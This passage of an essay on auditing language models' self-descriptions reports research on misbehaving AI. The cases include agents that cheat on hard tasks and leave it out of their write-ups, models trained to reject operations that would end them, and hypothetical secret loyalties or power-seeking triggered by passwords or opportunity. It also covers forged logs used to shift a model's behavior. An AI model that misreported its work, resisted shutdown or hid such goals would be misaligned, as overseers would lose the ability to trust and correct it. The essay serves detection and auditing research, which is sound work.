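If the model had instead abandoned correct answers in 30% of cases regardless of the user's job, the examiner would discard the claim about teachers. The examiner would count that error against the adapter, not against the model's self-knowledge. Without the adapter, the model still says that it abandons correct answers in 5% of cases, and the examiner would compare that claim with the model's record.

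## When a model checks its own track record

In the checks described so far, an outside examiner runs the trials, counts the results and compares them with the model's stated values. A model could also make the comparison itself. If it believes it values accuracy over approval, it would check whether its past behavior in many contexts fits that belief. If not, it would revise its description of itself, or at least report the conflict.

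The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1972 that people work out their attitudes partly by observing their own behavior. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) turns this theory into a procedure for simulated people. The simulated person summarizes its recent actions, then asks itself what kind of person it is, what kind of situation it is in, and what such a person would do there. The procedure forms a self-belief from behavior but doesn't test an existing one, and it has no way to catch a summary that leaves out actions that don't fit the belief.

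### Models that don't know their own goals

The forum post *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* calls an AI misaligned if it pursues goals fairly coherently across contexts and behaves egregiously in some of them. Such an AI is *unknowingly* misaligned if it is less confident than its human overseers that it will behave egregiously. For example, it might have a secret loyalty that only a password activates, or it might try to seize power only when an obvious opportunity makes it consider doing so. If asked beforehand, it could sincerely deny any such intention, so a lie detector would not flag the denial.

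The author considers three ways an AI could learn its own goals, and guesses how likely each is to fail.

| How the AI could learn its goals | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Introspection, by reading its own internal states | 25% |
| Reflection, by drawing conclusions from its past behavior or reasoning about future situations | 30% |
| Research, by running extensive experiments on itself | 60% |

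The last figure is the chance that humans could learn the AI's goals through such experiments while the AI could not. Multiplying the three gives

0.25 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.045

By this estimate, 4.5% of misaligned AIs would be uncertain of their own misalignment. The author calls the figures very quick guesses.

The multiplication is correct only if each figure assumes that the earlier routes have failed. If the author guessed each one separately, the product is probably too low, because an AI that is bad at introspection is likely to be bad at reflection too. All three could fail together in as many as 25% of cases. The estimated chance that introspection fails also looks low for today's models, whose self-reports contain little information specific to their own behavior. Raising it to 80% would raise the product to 14.4%. The author was estimating for near-future AIs and expects a higher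 figure for weaker ones.

The self-check is a form of reflection, and the post gives several reasons it might fail. Copies of a model may not share a memory, so one copy can't learn from what another did. A copy that knows it cheated on a coding test may still doubt that cheating predicts anything as serious as seizing power. Developers might also tell a model in training that a particular bad behavior is allowed and doesn't make it misaligned. The model would then learn less from having behaved that way.

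Another argument is that capable models will question their goals unprompted. An agent working on a long task has to keep checking each step against its purpose. Suppose it is sorting hotel reviews by how authentic they seem so that it can compare the hotels, which a user asked it to do. Nothing clearly stops it from then asking why it does what users ask. Training gives a model weights that produce certain behavior, not an explicit list of its highest goals, so the question has no ready answer. The model might conclude that its goal is to be helpful in the way its developers intended, or that preventing harm matters most and requires controlling people. With a long-term memory, it could store its conclusion and act on it later.

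If this argument is right, models will form beliefs about their goals whether or not anyone gives them a record of their behavior. A model reasoning abstractly could arrive at almost any account of its goals, but a count of what it did would rule out some of those accounts.

### Proposals for reviewing transcripts

OpenAI has reasoning models read real conversations and look for subtle signs in users' reactions that the AI's behavior did not benefit them. These models can find problems that the users missed, and more capable models are better at it. But the reviews look for bad behavior of any kind and don't test whether a model's account of itself is accurate.

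*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes an audit that compares AI companions' self-descriptions with their logs. It checks whether the mechanisms a companion says it uses to accumulate experience ever ran. Blandfort and Pawar suggest letting a system search its own behavioral record, which could allow it to describe itself accurately without introspection.

Before an audit, Zeng and colleagues asked the model what it might miss and what combination of pressures would push it past its limits. An auditor then tested the model over many turns, and a separate judge checked whether it had predicted a failure that occurred. However, the auditor read the model's answers first and could target the weaknesses it named, so a correct prediction may partly reflect where the auditor looked. In a self-check, whoever collects the model's track record should not see its predictions.

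### What the model needs

Suppose the invented model checks its claim that it abandons a correct answer in 5% of cases. It first has to write the figure down, because telling a model to keep a prediction in mind may not produce one. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told models to choose secretly from ten numbered options. The models' later answers were spread across all ten, because the instruction had not created a choice. When the researchers put a specific secret choice in the text a model could see, the model gave that choice about 99.9% of its answer probability.

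The models' explanations also matched whichever choice they had made. A model that sees its record before making a prediction could therefore produce an account that fits the record and present it as a belief it already held.

The model also needs records from other copies, preferably full logs rather than model-written summaries. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that cheat on very difficult tasks without making this clear in their output. Agents that continue the same project often don't mention the cheating either, probably in part because the earlier write-ups convinced them. This is one researcher's experience, not a controlled experiment, but it is a good reason not to let a model check itself against its own reports.

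The logs also have to include ordinary cases from varied contexts. If the developer kept only the conversations that users complained about, the invented model might see 120 cases in which it abandoned its answer and none of the 280 in which it kept it. Finally, the model needs a reason to believe the logs are genuine, which is the hardest condition to meet.

### Reading its own history

In the experiment closest to a self-check, Blandfort and Pawar showed models how often they had acted in a certain way under some conditions, such as how often they gave way in several exam subjects, and asked them to predict their rates under other conditions. The models' predictions correlated with their behavior at 0.19 on average, compared with 0.04 when they saw only a description of the situation. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same histories as an outside analyst, made predictions that correlated at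 0.28. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19).

The results varied widely between behaviors:

| Behavior | Model, description only | Model, own history | Outside analyst, same history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way under pushback | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Choosing a wrong answer for points | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Demographic bias | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
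| Breaking airline policy | 0.01 | 0.15 | −0.12 |

More than half of the analyst's average lead comes from the tests of lying. For pushback, the history helped the model as much as it helped the analyst.

The analyst might just be a better forecaster than the models it read about. To separate forecasting skill from self-knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar had six models read one another's histories as well as their own. The models forecast no better from their own histories than from another model's, with average correlations of 0.24 and 0.25. Telling a model whose history it was reading made no difference either, so the useful information was in the record.

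This makes the self-check a poor replacement for an outside examiner, but it may still be useful when the model can use the result in its own answers. If a user asks the invented model how much to trust it after an objection, an answer based on its record would be better than its stock answer of 5%.

### Training on the record

Developers could train a model to know what its record contains instead of showing it the record each time. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models. Each training example showed several similar questions and asked how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer "yes" to. The correct answer was the model's own measured rate, for example 83.

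They then tested whether the models could predict one of their own habits on new categories of question. The habit was how much more often a model endorsed a behavior when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". All four models improved. The correlation between prediction and behavior rose from −0.17 to about 0.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 0.76 to about 0.95 for Gemma-4-31B.

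But the training also changed the behavior. The measured habit shifted by an average of 0.27 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.05 in Gemma. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be. They call this a fixed-point problem. If M₀ is the original model and M is the current one, each round of training produces

G(M) = finetune(M₀, record of M)

and the training has succeeded only when the new model behaves like the one whose record it learned. Suppose developers train the invented model to say that it gives way in 30% of cases, and its actual rate then falls to 20%. They would have to measure it again, train the original model on the new figure, and repeat until the stated and measured rates agree. Nothing guarantees that they will.

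The improvement also did not reliably carry over to other behaviors. After this training, descriptions of how the model responds to pushback became less accurate in Llama and Gemma and more accurate in DeepSeek.

A different kind of training taught models to predict properties of their next response, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new examples rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but getting better at predicting a single reply did not teach it how often it behaves in a given way. The average correlation between its self-reports and its behavior across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

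### Describing itself from its choices

A model might also use its record to write a general description of itself and consult that later. *The Quine Test* measured how much of a model's behavior such a description captures. Ten models answered 110 questions about which of two options they preferred, such as a round figure or an exact one for a headline. The researchers then gave a description of one model to another model, or to a fresh copy of the one it described, and asked the same questions. They scored the similarity of the choices as

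F = 1 − average JSD(p, q)

where p and q are the two models' shares of answers for each option. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for completely opposite ones. If one model always picks an option and another picks it half the time, they score 0.69 on that question. A fresh copy of a model with no description scored 0.979 against its original, and unrelated models scored about 0.89.

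To test descriptions based on a track record, the researchers showed a model a list of its own past choices, without saying whose they were, and had it describe the system that made them. Other models that read the description became less like the model that wrote it, by 0.116 on average. The list had a serious flaw because the models' answers to its questions tended to change with the order of the options. With more stable questions, the drop in similarity was 0.031, which could be chance.

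Even fresh copies of the author model scored higher with a description it had written by introspection (0.904) than with one it had written from its stable choices (0.852). A description that another model wrote from the same choices scored 0.846, so the author model had no clear advantage in describing itself. These scores measure whether a reader of the description makes the same choices as the author model, so an accurate description could still score low if it is too vague.

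A plain list of the author's answers to all 110 questions worked much better, bringing other models to about 0.96. But a list of 50 to 57 answers to different questions gave no detectable improvement. This suggests that a model checking itself should look up cases close to the one in question rather than rely on a portrait based on unrelated choices.

Reading a self-description also changed the model that read it. When fresh copies read their own model's introspective self-description, their similarity to the original fell from 0.979 to 0.918. Another model's self-description lowered it to 0.926, while unrelated prose of similar length lowered it only to between 0.943 and 0.954. So most of the effect doesn't depend on the description being the model's own. After a self-check, the examiner has to measure the model again with its conclusions in the prompt, because reading them may have changed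 the behavior they describe.

Self-descriptions did transfer the preferences that the researchers had assigned in a written policy, but the author could read that policy while describing itself.

### The same judgment reads the evidence

If someone implanted the hypothetical model's belief about itself, the model might excuse giving in to a user as open-mindedness, or assume that the user's objection was good.

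Models can be biased about their own actions even without an implanted belief. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appears as their own earlier turn than when a user presents it in a fresh conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently help. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the remedy is to paste the record into a new conversation. Removing model names is also sensible, because *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favor the name of whichever model they currently believe they are.

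A belief trained into a model's weights remains there in a new conversation. The self-beliefs that Wu and colleagues trained into models persisted when the researchers gave the models another role, so asking a model to read its record as a neutral analyst may not be enough. Telling it to doubt itself may not help either, since models with false facts implanted through documents mostly kept them when told to do so.

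Leaving the model little to judge is more effective. If it has agreed in advance on what counts as a surrender and on a threshold of 31 in 400, a program can do the counting. If the program finds 120 surrenders, the model's beliefs about itself can't change that number, though the model can still object to the definition afterward. To test for bias, the examiner can show it the same 120 conversations labeled as another model's. If it excuses 40 when they are labeled as its own but only 5 when they are labeled as the other model's, its reading isn't reliable. Another model can also read the record, and Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that this would lose little accuracy.

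These precautions don't help if the belief has changed the model's behavior. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained five models to identify with different things, such as their weights or a single running instance. Although the training text contained no preferences or actions, the models became more likely to reject an operation that would end whatever they identified with. The average increase ranged from 8 to 52 percentage points, depending on what they identified with. A model that checked its record after such training would find real support for its belief.

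### A selected or forged record

Someone who can implant a belief may also be able to supply a record that confirms it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) tested whether models notice false claims about what they did. Each of 15 models chose the better of two responses and explained why. Wu then calmly told the model it had chosen the other response and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, but the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time.

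These models could still see their original answers. When the conversation contained only DeepSeek-R1's choice and not its reasoning, its acceptance rate for false claims rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected nearly all the false claims even without their reasoning to refer to. But a model reading logs of other conversations has no original to compare them with, so it might accept a well-made forgery even if it would have noticed a false claim about its last answer.

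Doubt about whether a record is authentic limits its strength as evidence. Let f be the chance that someone has forged the logs to contradict the model's claim. If the claim is true, a record of 120 surrenders in 400 would appear only in a forgery, so its probability is about f. Assume for simplicity that if the claim is false, the model would certainly see a record like this one. The record then multiplies the odds against the claim by about 1/f.

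Suppose the model starts 80% confident in its claim, so the odds that it is false are 0.25 to 1. With f = 0.1, those odds rise to 2.5 to 1, or a probability of about 71% that the claim is false. A longer record wouldn't raise this figure, because forging 4,000 conversations is as plausible as forging 400. Raising it would require better evidence that the logs are genuine.

The model could get such evidence by rerunning some of the trials. Suppose a forged log shows no surrenders, but the model's real rate is 30%. The chance of seeing none in 20 new trials is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. To run them, the model would need a way to start fresh copies of itself and see their unedited replies. Someone who controls everything the model sees could fake those replies too, and the model would have no way to detect it. An outside examiner with independent access to the model doesn't have this problem.

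Developers may also have honest reasons to withhold parts of the record. *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* points out that learning about a bad goal could lead an AI to pursue it more coherently, and could also remove its reason to keep pretending to be aligned, so that it does less useful work. But if the AI and its overseers both know what it wants, they may be more likely to reach an agreement that benefits both. If developers tell an AI about such a goal, the author suggests giving it evidence it can verify.

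A model that readily accepts records is also vulnerable to people who want to change its behavior. A user could show it made-up transcripts in which it helped with burglaries and argue that it therefore really values helping with them. The model should let records change its forecasts of its own behavior without automatically changing its standards. After reading genuine logs, the invented model should say that it gives way in about 30% of cases. It doesn't have to conclude that giving way is right, or stop trying to keep correct answers.

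### New situations

An AI's past conduct may be a poor guide to how it would act in situations that differ from those in the record. An AI with a loyalty that only a password activates could review thousands of its conversations and find nothing wrong. So could an AI that would seize power but has never had the opportunity. Long reflection, or learning how people have treated AIs, might also change how an AI behaves later.

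The problem appears even when the recorded behavior is much closer to the behavior being predicted. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, the records came from the same tests as the rates that the models had to predict, but the outside analyst's average correlation was still only 0.28. A model's record of giving way on history questions helps predict whether it will give way on chemistry questions, but much less than a few trials on chemistry would.

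A model can partly answer this objection by limiting what it claims. If the invented model's record covers exam questions and one objection from a stranger, its 30% forecast should apply only to those conditions. For a medical emergency or a user who objects ten times, it should say that it has no good estimate and ask for new trials. Abandoning correct answers in 30 of 100 ordinary conversations is enough to refute a claim that it always keeps them, but keeping them in all 100 would not show what it does in an emergency.

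## What a match or mismatch says about a belief's origin

The gap between the invented model's 5% claim and its 30% record would suggest an implanted belief only if such gaps were much rarer in ordinary models than in models with implants. That is doubtful, because ordinary models can develop the same gap in several ways.

### Other causes of a mismatch

The comparison with other models already introduced two causes, flattery and stock answers about AI assistants. The calculation below counts a belief as implanted only if someone set out to teach the model that particular claim. A broader definition could include even the stock answers, since a developer chose the example conversations that contain them.

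The wording of the question can also change the answer. Šekrst asked a finished version of OLMo 2 with about 1 billion weights whether it was conscious, and it said no in 23 of 25 runs. When told to answer in one word without hedging, it said no in 15 runs and yes in 9. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes in 19. The chat format had a larger effect than any rewording. Without the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the share of replies in which the model spoke as an AI fell from about 34% to 5%. A record of a model's behavior couldn't settle whether it is conscious, but if its answers about how it handles pushback are just as sensitive, that could create a mismatch between those answers and its behavior, or hide one.

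*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that debating, reading and doing research over a long conversation can change a model's stated beliefs more than its behavior, or the reverse. An examiner who questions a model in a fresh chat but observes its behavior at the end of a long one may therefore find a mismatch that would not appear in either chat alone.

It is also possible that someone changed the model's behavior but not its self-description. The inverted personas, which called themselves aligned after training on harmful data, may be an example. Their false statements could be left over from before that training.

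### From a mismatch to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a belief is implanted (I) after the examiner finds a mismatch (M):

P(I | M) = P(M | I) × P(I) / [P(M | I) × P(I) + P(M | O) × P(O)]

O stands for an ordinary model, one without the implant. P(I) is the *prior*, the probability of an implant before the check. The numbers that follow are all assumptions, chosen to show how the result depends on them.

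Suppose the prior is 5%, so that 50 of 1,000 models have an implanted belief. If 90% of those 50 models and 60% of the other 950 show a mismatch, that makes 45 models with an implanted belief and 570 without one. A mismatch therefore raises the examiner's estimate only slightly, from 5% to about 7% (45 of 615).

| Assumed mismatch rate with an implant | Assumed rate in ordinary models | Probability of an implant after a mismatch | After a match |
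|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 7% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 60% | 4% | 6% |

The third row assumes that half of implanted beliefs also change the model's behavior to match, so only the other half leave a mismatch. Mismatches are then *less* common with an implant than without one, and finding a mismatch slightly lowers the probability of an implant.

The second row assumes that ordinary models rarely describe themselves wrongly. The gaps researchers have measured make this implausible if the examiner simply compares a model's statements with its record. The examiner can reduce false positives by counting only mismatches that other models don't share, which would exclude the invented model's gap. But this stricter test also misses more implanted beliefs. If it flags 60% of implanted beliefs and 10% of ordinary models, a flagged belief has a 24% chance of being implanted.

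The result also depends on the prior. If the examiner distrusts the model's source, the prior might be 50%, and the rates in the first row would then give a posterior of 60%.

Combining mismatches on several claims helps less than one might expect. Two independent mismatches, each 1.5 times as likely with an implant as without, would raise the probability of an implant from 5% to about 11%. But a model that describes its response to pushback too favorably will probably describe its other behavior too favorably as well, so the second mismatch partly repeats the evidence from the first.

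### Why a match does not clear a model

In the third row, a match raises the probability of an implant from 5% to 6%, because an implanted belief that changes behavior produces a match. In the first row, a match lowers that probability to about 1%, but only on the assumption that nine in ten implants produce a mismatch. An examiner who doesn't know how often implanted beliefs shape behavior can't tell which row applies.

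A match can also arise because a stock answer happens to be correct, or because the trials never included a trigger. Someone who expects the check can also train the model to stick to its answers on exam questions, which a tester is likely to use. The model's behavior will then match its claim on those questions, though it might still give way when a customer disputes a bill. A match is good evidence that the claim is true in the tested situations, which is often what a user wants to know, but poor evidence about who put the claim in the model.

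### Is there a stable belief to trace?

The calculation assumes that the model has a belief with an origin. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind give reasons to doubt this. An observer who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often work out the third. For example, a hungry dog that heads for a plate probably believes there is food on it. But a language model's desires are uncertain too, so many combinations of belief and desire fit the same action, and in plain conversation its only actions are further statements.

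They also argue that a model's beliefs depend on context far more than a person's or an animal's do. In one experiment, they used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the idea. Telling it "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. In openly fictional scenarios, the model almost always identified as Gemini again when invited to stop role-playing. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, not just the part it was playing.

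For the invented model, the objection is that "I keep a correct answer" may belong to the assistant role, and that the model's claim would be different in another role. The model would then have no single belief that someone could have implanted. Fine-tuning a belief into a model doesn't solve this, because researchers still have to test whether the model holds it. Smith and colleagues suspect that a belief's stability across contexts depends mostly on its content, not its origin. If so, instability isn't evidence that a belief was implanted either.

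Dung and Thormann (2026) add that role-play is inherently hard to distinguish from intentional behavior, and that it is often unclear what a role-play explanation predicts. One commenter in a discussion of *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* on the forum LessWrong doubted that the distinction means much for a model whose assistant character may be only its most probable one. Another commenter responded to the paper by saying that one can measure whether a model believes many factual statements.

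The best reply builds on Smith and colleagues' own definition, which is that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. Whether a model has a stable belief then becomes an empirical question, as *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* also argues. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested it directly. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, including whether a patient needs a test for kidney disease, and asked about each case in 16 ways. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. They then looked for one number per case, z, that would account for all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

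logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

The number z, between 0 and 1, represents the strength of the belief, while α and β are fixed for each prompt. β must be positive so that a stronger belief always makes a "yes" more likely. Without such restrictions, a single number could encode any behavior, so a good fit would mean little.

For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some prompts correctly ranked the answers to other prompts about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. Answers still depended on context. When two of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, about half the variation in their probabilities for a given case came from which piece of reasoning they were continuing.

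Smolin and Wilder tested one-off decisions about the world, not a model's beliefs about itself. An examiner could adapt their method, but would have to choose the right behavior to predict. A person who wrongly believes they are punctual will still arrive late, but the belief will show in their plans, such as promising to meet someone on the hour. Similarly, the invented model's belief should predict whether it would bet on keeping its answer or recommend itself for a job with argumentative customers. If those choices fit a rate of about 5% across many prompts, the model has a belief in the predictive sense, and the trials show that the belief is false. If they don't, the 5% is probably just a phrase the model produces.

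A role and a belief also appear to differ inside the network, at least in degree. Sturgeon and colleagues used a truth probe to score false statements on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Training Llama on a historical character's sample answers raised the scores of that character's outdated beliefs by only 0.05. More thorough character training raised them by 0.12. In a model with emergent misalignment, the scores of false statements about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, rose by 0.28.

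Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 model organisms whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning and affect tasks outside their training. One, which believes the user is female, uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French but denies knowing the user's gender. However, when Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of existing organisms, they found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They also point out that showing a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can verify only beliefs that some method can already detect. Both problems apply if an examiner uses model organisms to estimate the 90% in the calculation.

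An examiner can therefore still show that a claim is false under a particular prompt, despite the objection. But the examiner should ask for the claim under several prompts before looking for its origin. If the model's answer is 5% as an assistant and 40% as a tutor, the examiner has two claims to explain.

### Earlier versions of the model

Developers often save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. With access to them, the examiner can ask each copy about pushback and run the same trials on it. Suppose the examiner suspects the last stage of the invented model's training. Two different histories could lead to the same final mismatch:

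| | Stated rate before the last stage | Measured rate before | Stated rate after | Measured rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | 28% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| History B | 5% | 6% | 5% | 30% |

In history A, the last training stage changed the model's claim about itself but not its behavior, as implanting a false belief would. In history B, the last stage changed the behavior, which made a previously accurate claim false. Tests on the final model alone could not distinguish the two histories.

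Šekrst used checkpoints to find when a real self-description appeared. At the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 gave a probability of 0.0013 to "feelings" as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". After training on example conversations, the probability rose to 0.25. It barely changed after the next stage, which trained the model on comparisons between answers, but the model then claimed an inner life in 12% of its replies to direct questions, down from 25%. Similarly, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that a larger model, OLMo-3 32B, began to react differently to its own text than to other models' text only after training on example conversations.

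The values that a model expresses can also appear early in post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same small Llama model on two sets of conversations and asked it about topics such as immigration. The share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points with one set, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. With the other set, it rose by 1 point, while the share of supportive answers rose by 15. Later training on standard pairs of better and worse answers usually changed the model's values little, because both answers in a pair expressed similar values. Training on pairs built to have a clear contrast in values could change them too, so an examiner can't assume that a belief came from the earlier conversations.

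Checkpoints can narrow the search to one training stage, but they don't show whether anyone intended the belief. A developer might have caused history A by accident, with training conversations that praise steadfast assistants in general.

### The training data

The training data can provide better evidence of whether the belief was implanted on purpose. Thousands of documents repeating that this particular model keeps correct answers would be hard to explain as an accident. But finding them doesn't prove that they caused the claim. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studied models that make predictions from tables, distinguishes between knowing where training data came from and knowing how the model would have behaved without it. To test how the model would have behaved, the examiner can retrain it from the checkpoint before the suspect stage, leave out those documents, and ask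 the question again. If the stated rate is now 28% instead of 5%, the documents caused the lower figure.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers also estimate which training examples influenced an answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the conclusion they want. *DebugLM* (2026) instead trains a model to associate its data with tags that identify the source. This works only if the developer adds the tags during training.

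Searching the training data for the claim can also miss its cause. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a preference for cats by training it only on sequences of numbers.

### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

If the examiner has the model before and after fine-tuning but not the data, a comparison of their internal activity may reveal what the training was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method for this called the Activation Difference Lens. It runs both models on the first few tokens of 10,000 random web texts and records their activations, the numbers that a middle layer passes on. For each position j, it calculates

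δⱼ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

The web texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, so whatever remains in the average is present in the tuned model's activity regardless of what it reads. The method interprets this average, δⱼ, in two ways. It inserts δⱼ into the model's activity on a short prompt and records which words the model then predicts. It also adds a multiple of δⱼ to the model's activity while the model writes. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first technique produced words such as "culinary", and the second made the model answer a request for a joke with a cake recipe.

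Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 model organisms, 20 of them trained on documents containing false facts. An AI investigator saw the lens results and could send up to five prompts to both models. It identified at least the broad subject or nature of the training for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for investigators that could only chat with the models, even with 50 prompts. Identifying details was harder. The investigator with the lens earned one of the top two grades, out of five, for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for those without it. The lens also revealed the love of cats, which a search of the number sequences would have missed.

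These results probably overstate how well the method would find a carefully made implant. Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting to training data that all concerns one subject. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no investigator's average grade exceeded 2. The document training described earlier, which implanted beliefs about cakes and gravity, used the same mixture, so a model can hold such a belief without a trace that the lens can detect. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant also left little or no trace. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the test did not include behaviors that depend on a trigger.

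*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method, which compares the scores that the two models give to every possible next token and counts which tokens fine-tuning raises most often. It requires only the models' output scores. It outperformed the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture of training data and unrelated text tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as training data. On a Llama model trained with the 52 supposed reward-model biases, it found words related to at least a third of them, such as "chocolate" for a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. The results still depend on the choice of text. Words for colors, which relate to a bias about Spanish answers, appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text.

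Another method uses sentences to describe activation differences. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word from most models trained to hide one, but their method was worse than the leading methods at identifying emergent misalignment.

For the invented model, words such as "objection" and "steadfast" would suggest that fine-tuning had something to do with pushback, but not whether it taught the model to keep its answers or only to say that it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that it is hard to attribute a feature of a fine-tuned model to the fine-tuning. The examiner therefore still needs the pushback trials on both versions, and the training data if available.

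### Results and next steps

| Result | What it suggests about origin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch that other models share | Very little, since a stock answer or flattery would explain it | Report the claim as false and do not infer an implant |
| Mismatch that other models don't share | An implant is more likely, but so is a recent change in behavior | Test earlier checkpoints |
| Match | An implanted belief may have shaped the behavior | Test other claims that the belief implies, in new contexts |
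| Stated rate changes with the prompt | There may be no single belief to trace | Report each context separately |
| One training stage changed the claim but not the behavior | That stage produced the false claim, on purpose or by accident | Search its data, then retrain without the suspect examples |
| One training stage changed the behavior but not the claim | The self-description is probably out of date | Look for what changed the behavior |
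| Activation differences point to the subject of the claim | Fine-tuning probably concerned that subject | Run the trials on the model before and after fine-tuning |
| Activation differences show nothing relevant | Very little, since mixed training data can hide the trace | Compare output scores, using several kinds of text |
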